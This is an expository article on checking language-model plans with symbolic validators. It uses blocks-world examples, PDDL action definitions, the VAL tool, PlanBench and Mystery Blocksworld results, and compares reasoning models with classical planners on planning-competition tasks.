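# Checking language-model plans against a symbolic world model

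## States, actions and preconditions in the blocks world

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write such plans, but a plan that reads sensibly may still contain an impossible step. One remedy is to run the plan through a symbolic world model, an explicit, deterministic program that stores the exact state of a small world. The program rejects any action that is impossible in the current state and computes the next state for any action that is possible. Connecting a language model's proposed actions to such a program is one of the things researchers mean by grounding.

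Much of this research uses the blocks world, a table with a few blocks on it and an arm that moves one block at a time. It is small enough to follow on paper. Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge in *Blocks World* that the domain has little direct practical significance, but say it has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s.

### A plan that fails at its third step

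Suppose block C is on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A plausible plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. This plan fails at the third step because C is still on A, even though the arm can perform each kind of action and the plan correctly builds the tower from the bottom up.

| Step | Action | Conditions the action needs | State afterwards |
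|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | C on A, A on table, B on table, C clear, B clear, hand empty |
| 1 | Pick up B | B clear, B on table, hand empty: all true | C on A, A on table, C clear, arm holding B |
| 2 | Stack B on C | Arm holding B, C clear: both true | B on C, C on A, A on table, B clear, hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty: A is not clear | None |

A validator is a program that executes a plan in a formal model and reports the first step that fails. Here it would report that the third action, "pick up A", fails because one precondition, that A is clear, does not hold. It would not execute the fourth action. A plan that works has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

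The check fails at step 3, but the mistake comes earlier. Steps 1 and 2 pass because a step-by-step check detects impossible actions, not unhelpful ones, yet they leave A under two blocks instead of one. The quickest way to recover is to take B off C and put it back on the table, which takes two actions and restores the starting position, and then to carry out the six-action plan. That adds eight actions to the two already taken, for a total of ten.

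Planning researchers call this problem Sussman's anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who popularized it; Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it. Planning programs of the early 1970s handled it badly because they finished one half of the goal before turning to the other. A program that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can move B onto C, while one that puts B on C first, as in the plan above, buries A under both blocks.

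### The terms

A state is the complete set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the set is false. A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action can go ahead. An effect is a fact that the action changes, and there are two sorts: an add effect becomes true, a delete effect becomes false. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, write the three sets for an action *a* as pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*), and compute the state that follows *s* as

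*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The formula removes the delete effects from *s* and then adds the add effects. It applies only when every member of pre(*a*) is in *s*. Otherwise there is no next state, so the last row of the table has "None". The function is therefore partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. Gupta and Nau likewise leave the result of a whole plan undefined if any of its actions is inapplicable.

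The check is therefore simple and requires no judgement about blocks. At step 3, the program looks for three facts in a set of five. It finds that A is on the table and that the hand is empty, but it does not find that A is clear.

A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, define both properties more generally, for plans in which actions take time and quantities such as a battery's charge change continuously. The four-action plan above is not executable. Its first two actions alone form a plan that is executable but not valid, because they put B on C and leave A at the bottom. The six-action plan is valid, and so is the clumsy ten-action one, because validity sets no limit on length. Verma and colleagues call a plan optimal if it reaches the goal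 in the fewest actions, and satisficing if it takes more.

An executable plan has exactly one trace, which is the sequence of states from start to finish. Two people who run the same plan in the same model get the same states, so they have no reason to disagree when a plan fails.

### The four actions in PDDL

Planners and validators need these definitions in a machine-readable form. The standard language for this is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) designed for a planning competition and described in *PDDL*. They wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what each one changes, and they deliberately left out advice on which action to use for which goal. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain contains the facts and actions that all problems of one kind share, and the problem contains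 the objects, the initial state and the goal.

The domain file *4 Op-blocks world* describes the blocks world with five kinds of fact: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear, the hand is empty, the hand is holding a block. Its four actions, with the variables renamed and the add effects moved to the front, are these:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
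  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))

(:action put-down
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (holding ?b)
  :effect (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b)
               (not (holding ?b))))

(:action stack
  :parameters (?b ?under)
  :precondition (and (clear ?under) (holding ?b))
  :effect (and (handempty) (on ?b ?under) (clear ?b)
               (not (holding ?b)) (not (clear ?under))))

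(:action unstack
  :parameters (?b ?under)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (on ?b ?under) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (clear ?under) (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (on ?b ?under)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and a "not" inside an effect marks a delete effect. Pick-up takes a block from the table and unstack takes one from the top of another block, so lifting B at the start requires a different action from lifting C.

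Some lines that look pedantic are necessary. For instance, a block stops being clear when the arm picks it up. Without that delete effect, the rules would let the arm stack a block on itself, since the arm would be holding the block and the block would also be clear. By convention, any fact that an action's effects do not mention stays the same, which saves many lines. C therefore remains on A throughout steps 1 and 2 of the failed plan, although neither action refers to A.

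Whoever writes the domain also decides when a validator can detect a mistake. PDDL allows conditions in an action's effects as well as in its precondition. In the manual's example, a person can attempt to put an object into a briefcase that is somewhere else, but the action changes nothing. A validator would accept the action and detect the error only later, when another action needed the object to be in the briefcase or the final state missed the goal. The four blocks-world actions have no conditional effects, so any action attempted in the wrong state fails immediately.

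### What VAL does

Howey and colleagues describe VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans. They built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and later extended it for work on space operations. VAL takes a domain, a problem and a plan. Starting from the initial state, it goes through the actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and applying its effects, and then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

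In its simplest form, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. A verbose option also lists which actions failed. A further component gives repair advice based only on the preconditions that do not hold. For the failed plan above, the only advice would be to make "A is clear" true before step 3.

The advice does not include which actions would bring that about, or what else those actions would undo. Suppose someone follows it by inserting four actions before step 3: unstack B from C, put B down, unstack C from A, put C down. A is now clear, and the rest of the plan can be carried out. It ends with A on B, B on the table, and C by itself. All eight actions in the repaired plan are possible, but the plan misses half of the goal, because clearing A meant taking B off C, the one part of the goal already achieved. VAL would then report that B is not on C, and the plan would need another repair.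 Howey and colleagues intended this cycle for human planners. They note that turning the advice into a repair is, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself.

A validator may itself have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that the optimisations in VAL's code sometimes obscure how it relates to the definition of PDDL, so VAL may not implement the intended rules exactly. This is a greater concern for PDDL's advanced features than for its core, which is all the blocks world needs and leaves little room for differing interpretations.

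### How large the problem is

With only a few blocks, a computer can examine every state. Kvarnström (2018), in *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, counts the states the arm can reach when all the blocks start side by side on the table, including those in which it is holding a block. There are 22 with three blocks, 125 with four and 866 with five. Helmert (2025), in *B3. State-Space Search*, gives 73 for four blocks and 501 for five because he excludes states in which the arm is holding a block. The two sets of figures are consistent. With five blocks, the arm can hold any one of them while the other four are in any of 73 arrangements, which adds 5 × 73 = 365 states to the 501, for a total of 866.

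Those 866 states have 2,090 transitions between them, few enough for a program to list them all easily and find a shortest plan between any two states. Five blocks also give 41 facts that can each be true or false, which makes about 2.2 trillion combinations. Nearly all of these are impossible, such as those that put a block in two places at once. A program that starts from a valid arrangement and applies only the four actions never reaches an impossible combination, but a text can describe any of them.

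The number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Helmert's count passes 58 million at ten blocks and reaches about 589 quadrillion at eighteen. Kvarnström calculates that Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard exhaustive method, would need 10^1715 seconds to solve a tower-building problem with 400 blocks, even if it examined 10^20 states a second. He remarks that this kind of blind search can identify which actions are applicable but not which contribute to the goal. The step check has the same limitation, which blind search overcomes only by trying every possibility.

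Finding a valid plan requires no search. Gupta and Nau describe a method that always works, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so a problem with *m* blocks takes at most 2*m* moves. Each move is a pick-up or unstack followed by a put-down or stack, so the plan has at most 4*m* actions. The time needed to write the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem. In the 1990s, Slaney and Thiébaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* reported programs that could plan for ten thousand blocks in a second and produce plans close to the shortest.

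Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks. Suppose block *a* stands above *c* and has to end up above *e*, while block *d* stands above *e* and has to end up above *c*. Neither can reach its final position until the other has moved, so one of them must first go on the table. A single deadlock is easy to break, but when many overlap, moving one block may break several at once, and it is hard to choose the smallest set of blocks to move aside.

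Even a single block can cause a deadlock, which is what goes wrong in the worked example. Gupta and Nau's formula gives the length of the shortest plan as one move for every block not yet in its final position, plus one for each extra move that deadlocks force. At the start, none of the three blocks is in its final position and there is no deadlock, so three moves, or six actions, are enough. After steps 1 and 2, B is on C, as the goal requires, but C is in the wrong place, so B has to come off and go back on after C has moved. The formula now gives four moves, or eight further actions.

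A short program following the recipe would pass every blocks-world test that asks only for a valid plan, so the computational difficulty of planning cannot excuse a system that fails one. A perfect score does not prove foresight either, because the recipe needs none. Asking for the shortest plan is more demanding, but Slaney and Thiébaux offer a specialised program that finds optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks.

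Every action in the blocks world can also be undone. Put-down and pick-up reverse each other, as do stack and unstack, so a bad step may delay the goal but never makes it unreachable. Kvarnström gives cracking an egg as an example of an action that cannot be undone.

### What a language model does instead

A language model writes a plan the same way it writes any other text. It uses the request and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, describes them as essentially predicting the next word in a sentence. This procedure doesn't require the model to keep track of where the blocks are. The model may still track them accurately, either in its internal computation or by writing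 out their positions between steps. But if the tracking goes wrong, no rule stops the model from continuing the plan, whereas VAL stops at step 3 because of the missing fact.

The omission is easy to make in English because "pick up A" is grammatical whatever is on top of A. The wording implies that A is free, and a reader who is not picturing the table will assume that it is. "Pick up A" is also the natural step to write after "stack B on C" when the goal is to have A on B.

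Rules written in English are loose in the same way. PlanBench describes the four actions to its models in plain sentences. Under these rules, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it and nobody has picked it up, and after unstacking a block, the speaker is holding it. The rules don't include that the block underneath is now clear or that the upper block is no longer on it, though any person infers both without noticing.

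In PDDL, both must be listed separately in the effects of unstack, because a validator treats "clear" only as a label that actions switch on and off. If the domain omits the line that makes the lower block clear, A is never marked clear, and VAL will reject the correct six-action plan at its fifth action.

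## PlanBench: early models' plans checked by a validator

Early tests of language models as planners mostly used everyday tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen or planning a wedding. These tasks came without exact rules, so people judged the plans by reading them. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that human judges often accept plausible plans that nobody could carry out.

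PlanBench, which the same group released in 2022 and expanded in 2023, uses VAL to check models' plans. A generator produces a random problem in PDDL, and a template turns it into English. The prompt gives the rules of the domain, usually one solved problem as an example, and then the new problem. The model must write one action per line so that a parser can turn the answer back into PDDL for VAL to run. An answer counts as wrong if the parser cannot find a plan in it.

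The main domain is Blocksworld, the benchmark version of the blocks world with the four actions given above. Its 600 problems have three to five blocks each, and the simple recipe from the previous section solves all of them.

### What GPT-4 scored

The group tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, between March and June 2023, with random word choice turned off. GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 206 of the 600 problems (34%). InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, solved 41. The group also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 of them (78%) wrote a valid plan. Of those plans, 35 were as short as possible, although the instructions did not ask for short plans.

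The test accepts valid plans even when they aren't optimal, as one of GPT-4's successes shows. A yellow block was on an orange one, a red block was on a blue one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 took both pairs apart before stacking orange on red, which took six actions. Four would have been enough, since red could have stayed on blue.

Writing a valid plan is only one of PlanBench's eight tests. Valmeekam and colleagues report these results for Blocksworld, with the last test in three versions:

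| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 34% | 7% |
| Write a plan of the lowest possible cost | 33% | 6% |
| Check a given plan and identify what is wrong with it | 59% | 12% |
| Predict the state after a series of actions | 32% | 1% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48% | 7% |
| Apply the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 28% | 10% |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 65% | 17% |
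| Solve the example again, with its goals in a different order | 77% | 78% |
| Solve the example again, with part of its goal left out | 87% | 78% |
| Solve the example again, with more facts in its goal | 58% | 61% |

The fourth row matters most for grounding. In that test, the model receives a starting state and a series of actions that are all possible, and has to write down the resulting state. GPT-4 got it right about as rarely as it wrote a valid plan, even though it didn't have to choose any actions.

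### Mystery Blocksworld

Names such as "pick up" and "clear" let a model draw on knowledge from outside the prompt. To find out how much GPT-4 depended on these names, the group obfuscated them, replacing them with arbitrary ones while leaving the planning problem unchanged. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. The disguised problem is exactly as hard as the original for a classical planner, which searches for a plan using only the PDDL description. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular domain.

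GPT-4's scores collapsed. The table gives the number of valid plans out of 600, using results from the 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues:

| Prompt | Blocksworld | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | not reported |
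| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not reported |

The two versions of the English prompts differ in more than the names they use, so the comparison is imperfect. The plain version uses the loosely worded rules described in the previous section, whereas the Mystery version lists every precondition and effect, so GPT-4 did worse with the more complete rules. In the PDDL prompts only the names change, and the score without an example still falls from 106 to 3.

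GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none of the disguised problems when the prompts were in English. It answered that most of them had no solution.

### Scoring the plans under looser rules

A validator's verdict doesn't show how badly a plan failed, so the group scored GPT-4's Blocksworld plans again under relaxed rules, which planning programs use to estimate how far away a goal is. One relaxation ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. The other ignores preconditions, so every action goes ahead and has its usual effects.

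In the problem from the previous section, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Four faulty plans for this problem show what each relaxation isolates.

| Plan | Real rules | Delete effects ignored | Preconditions ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Fails at step 2: hand not empty | Valid | Valid | Valid |
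| Pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Fails at step 3: A not clear | Fails at step 3 | Valid | Valid |
| Clear A, stack A on B, take A off again, stack B on C | A not on B at the end | Valid | A not on B at the end | Valid |
| Clear A, stack A on B | B not on C at the end | B not on C at the end | B not on C at the end | B not on C at the end |

A plan that fails only because an earlier action undid a condition it needs later becomes valid when delete effects are ignored. The plan in the first row never puts C down, but this no longer matters because the hand still counts as empty. The second plan still fails because A was never clear. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of this relaxation, describes the results as short-cuts that do not work in reality.

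Ignoring preconditions lets a plan pass if its actions would together reach the goal, even if some of them are impossible. The final state can then be impossible too. The second plan ends with A on B, B on C and C still on A, which is a ring of blocks, but it passes because both goal facts are true.

With both relaxations applied, no action can fail or undo anything. A plan then misses the goal only if the goal contains a fact that was false at the start and that no action in the plan makes true. For example, if the goal is to have B on C, a plan fails only if B doesn't start on C and the plan never stacks it there. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed this test.

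Comparing the goal with the list of actions would have been enough to reject those plans, without a simulation, and neglected delete effects cannot explain why they failed. The other 61% or so contained the actions needed to make the goal facts true at some point, but at most 36% were valid under the real rules, even with the best prompt. At least a quarter of all the plans therefore had the necessary actions but broke a rule or undid part of the goal. Correctness also rose under each relaxation separately, but many plans, like the one in the first row, pass under either, so the size of the rise does not measure how often GPT-4 forgot a delete effect.

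The faulty plans were still useful to a program that could repair them. LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and removes its flaws, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. A third of GPT-4's plans were already valid, which lowered its average. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans did not help LPG, which needed 16.1 steps from them and 15.8 from an empty plan.

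### Recalled plans

Researchers have proposed that these failures occur because models reproduce plans from similar text, lose track of the state, neglect delete effects, or rely on familiar names. A single bad plan may have more than one of these causes.

According to the recall hypothesis, a model adapts a plan it has seen before without working out what each action would do. PlanBench's tests with a reworded goal support this. When only the order of the goals changes, copying the example plan gives a valid answer. InstructGPT-3 scored 78% on this test, slightly above GPT-4, although it solved only 7% of new problems. When the new goal contains extra facts, a copied plan may not achieve all of them, and both models' scores dropped to around 60%. However, these results are evidence of copying from the prompt, which is easier to demonstrate than recall from training data.

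*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) includes a plan that looks like one for a different problem. Block B was on C, but the model, Qwen-Coder, began by unstacking A from C, which is impossible. Swapping A and B throughout its eight-action plan gives all six actions of the correct plan in the right order, plus two unnecessary ones. The model may have reproduced a familiar sequence with the wrong letters or misread the starting position. On average, only the first 2.65 actions were executable in the plans that Armony and colleagues collected, while a classical planner's solutions averaged 8.4 actions.

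GPT-4 produced correct plans about a third of the time. Word-for-word recall cannot fully explain this, because PlanBench's problems are random and GPT-4 had to adapt what it learned from its training text to new arrangements. GPT-3, an older model, solved only 122 of the 600 test problems (20%), even after training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems.

### Losing track of the state

A model can fail at planning because it chooses the wrong actions or because it misrepresents the current state. *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) separated these two causes by testing single skills in five domains, including Blocksworld and Ferry, in which a boat carries cars between docks.

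In one experiment, seven models were given a starting state and a series of actions, then asked to describe the resulting state. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, was right 69% of the time on average. Its scores ranged from 90% on Ferry to 16% on Depots, which has many types of object. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, came second with 39%. In another experiment, the models were given a state and four actions and asked to pick the possible one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71%, where guessing would give 25%. On Blocksworld, it scored 68% for predicting states and 62% for picking the possible action.

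These tests cover effects and preconditions and set no goal, so poor foresight cannot explain the errors. Hirsch and colleagues found further evidence in their own planner, SimPlan, which uses a small trained language model to rank possible actions and a conventional planning tool to track the state. SimPlan solved 56% of large Blocksworld problems and every large Ferry problem, but none of either when the state was not updated. Its language model was far smaller than GPT-4, so the result shows how much SimPlan's design depends on an accurate state, but is weaker evidence of what a large model can track unaided.

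Having the model write down the state after every action might help it keep track. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, using an example that gave the state before and after each action and explained why the action was possible. The number of valid plans rose only from 206 to 214. Losing track of the state could still be a cause of failure, because a model that predicts states badly will also write down wrong states and base its next steps on them.

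*ACPBench* (2024) tests seven skills needed for planning, such as deciding whether an action is possible in a given state or whether a series of actions reaches a goal. It covered 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Armony and colleagues note that small models trained for these tasks could outperform larger ones. They report that success on most questions remained below 60% on ACPBench-Hard, a 2025 version that requires open-ended answers.

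### Neglected delete effects

Hirsch and colleagues examined 30 mistakes and found that models often put one object in two places or states at once. They described a ball as both in the robot's grip and in a room, and a block as clear although another block was on top of it. In other cases, the models seemed to have ignored an action. For example, a model still listed a car at the dock after it had boarded the ferry.

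A missing delete effect would produce the error with the ball. Picking up the ball makes "the robot holds the ball" true and "the ball is in the room" false, but the model recorded only the first change. In the update formula from the previous section, this amounts to adding add(*a*) without first removing del(*a*). The errors then accumulate, because a state that keeps old facts seems to allow actions that are no longer possible.

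The car and dock examples fit the same explanation, but the model could also have skipped the action entirely. Thirty mistakes from several models and domains are too few to show how often either happens.

### How small errors compound

A plan is valid only if every action is possible, so even a low error rate becomes a serious problem over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 12-step plan succeeds 54% of the time and a 40-step plan 13% of the time. In Blocksworld, a 40-step plan makes only 20 moves, because each move takes two steps.

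Hirsch and colleagues found a steep decline of this kind in state tracking. Success at predicting the state fell by an average of 80% as the number of actions rose from one to seven. A constant success rate of about 76% for each additional action would produce the same fall.

Compounding errors also make some failures hard to interpret. When Hirsch and colleagues trained a version of Code Llama on small problems, it solved 96% of new Blocksworld problems of similar size and none of the large ones. This doesn't prove that it had learned only patterns for small problems, because solutions to the large problems averaged 357 actions across the five domains. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a plan of that length correctly less than 3% of the time.

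Independence is only an approximation. A plan fails at its first error, so its success depends on the chance that each step is right when all the earlier ones were right. That chance varies from problem to problem. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 95%, but 51% of its 40-step plans succeed, instead of the 13% expected if every step had a 95% chance of being right. The chance may also fall as a plan goes on, if the model has more changes to keep track of.

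GPT-4's results do not fit the simple formula well. If a constant error rate were the main cause of failure, short plans should have succeeded much more often than long ones. Valmeekam and colleagues found that problems with shorter solutions were not necessarily easier for GPT-4. However, the problems had at most five blocks, so the range of solution lengths was narrow.

### Changing the names in 2026

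In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi replaced the names in Blocksworld gradually, rather than all at once as in Mystery Blocksworld. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, on 40 Blocksworld problems in PDDL, giving meaningless names to a growing share of the actions and facts. The states, rules and shortest plans stayed the same.

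| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model wrote a plan for every problem at every level, unlike GPT-3.5 three years earlier, and Debnath and colleagues attribute the entire decline to malformed and impossible actions. A user would therefore have had no warning from the model that the new names were causing errors. Some of the errors may have been wrong action names, because the checker also rejected any action whose name did not belong to the renamed domain.

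With 40 problems, the fall from 67.5% to 40.0% means 11 fewer valid plans, and the small rise at the end could easily be due to chance. But on different samples of 40 in the same paper, the same model solved more disguised Blocksworld problems (35%) than ordinary ones (30%), and Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this. The gradual test is better evidence about the effect of names because it used the same problems at every level, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

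Some names do more damage than others. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, published in November, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models' plans fail. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. The targets included two reasoning models from 2025, a generation that copes better with ordinary obfuscation than GPT-4 did. The table gives their success on Blocksworld when they had one attempt and no example:

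| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Names from the trained attacker | 33% | 40% |

Random words caused nearly all of o4-mini's drop in performance, while the choice of words mattered much more for DeepSeek-R1. The names were deliberately chosen to make planning harder, so these results are weak evidence of how names in ordinary use would affect a model.

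Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the disguised names meant. In a simple navigation task, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies that had made its plans fail. It usually planned successfully once the problem was rewritten with the recovered names. The translation was somewhat harder in Blocksworld, but the model still recovered most of the names. So the disguised rules contained enough information for the model to understand the problem, but it did not reliably use that information when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time.

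## Reasoning models on new planning-competition tasks

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had run it on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. It wrote valid plans for 587 of them (98%), while the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had managed 376. It also made the first real progress on the disguised versions. The table gives the number of valid plans out of 600 when the prompt contained no solved example:

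| Names | Best earlier model | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 376 | 340 | 587 |
| Misleading words | 5 | 115 | 317 |
| Random strings | 0 | not reported | 224 |

The smaller o1-mini did worse than Llama with the original names but far better with the misleading ones, which suggests that reasoning helps most when a model can't rely on familiar names.

On 110 longer Blocksworld problems, with six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview's success rate fell to 24%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. One problem started with six blocks in a tower, ordered A, C, E, F, B, D from the bottom, and the goal was the tower E, F, A, C, B, D. The model put D on the table, picked up B and stacked it on C, which is impossible because E and F were still on top of C. VAL would reject the plan at this fourth action. The plan is nearly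 right, though, because its last 20 actions reach the goal if the arm puts B on the table instead and skips the next two actions, which put D back on B.

Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a fact to the goal, such as by requiring C to be on D and D on C at once. The model correctly labelled 27 impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for 54. One answer included the reasoning that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C. With random strings for names, the model correctly labelled only 16 of the 100 impossible, and it wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

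The improvement was expensive. Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per 100 problems for o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds to answer an ordinary Blocksworld problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### 360 tasks in eight domains

PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems never need more than 16 actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder tasks. Its test has 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 actions. The researchers first posted their results in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026.

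Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a short checklist that included a reminder that every action must be applicable when its turn comes. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length.

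| Domain | Task | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
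| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (of 360) | | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu. That lead depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, where Gemini was 21 tasks ahead, Scorpion Maidu would win by 211 to 201. Each task was attempted only once, so a few of the differences may also be due to chance. The results therefore support the word "rival" in the title better than a claim that models have overtaken planners.

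Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Miconic is an odd exception. Carrying the passengers one at a time gives a valid plan, and every planner solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. Because the strategy is so simple, the most likely cause is a bookkeeping error somewhere in a very long plan. The largest Miconic task has 470 passengers, and the longest plan LAMA found there has 1,438 actions. In Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles share the work, Gemini solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA.

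GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, released less than four months after GPT-4.1, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the improvement, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effects of OpenAI's other changes.

Several of the valid plans have more than 200 actions, and one that GPT-5 wrote for Miconic has 1,729. Under the previous section's simple formula for compounding errors, a model must get each action right 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing a plan that long, but one success does not show that GPT-5 is that accurate.

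### Disguised names and the recall hypothesis

These results help test the recall hypothesis, the idea that a model adapts plans it has seen before. Corrêa and colleagues generated the tasks themselves, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the solutions. The researchers also tested the models on a version of every task with random strings replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects.

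| Model | Original names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Every model lost something, so names still matter. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu's 234.

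Random strings do not fully disguise the domains, however. In its reasoning about the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, after which it can draw on whatever its training text contained about them. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, which is why Corrêa and colleagues think recall cannot be the whole explanation. Its score fell from 141 to 134 in these four domains and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised. Both groups lost seven tasks, whereas the unrecognised domains should have lost more if recognition were keeping the scores up.

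One weakness in this argument is that the available reasoning may be incomplete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface provides only a high-level summary of what Gemini writes. The model could have recognised Miconic without this appearing in the summary.

Recognition also occurs in smaller models. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of disguised names. When the names were random strings, the model identified the task as Blocksworld, translated the names and finished in about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Its successful answers under other disguises typically took 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that the model's training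 data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. Random strings may also be easier to ignore than misleading words because they carry no meaning. QwQ-32B did worst, with success rates as low as 5%, when the false names formed a coherent story, such as gardening or a court case.

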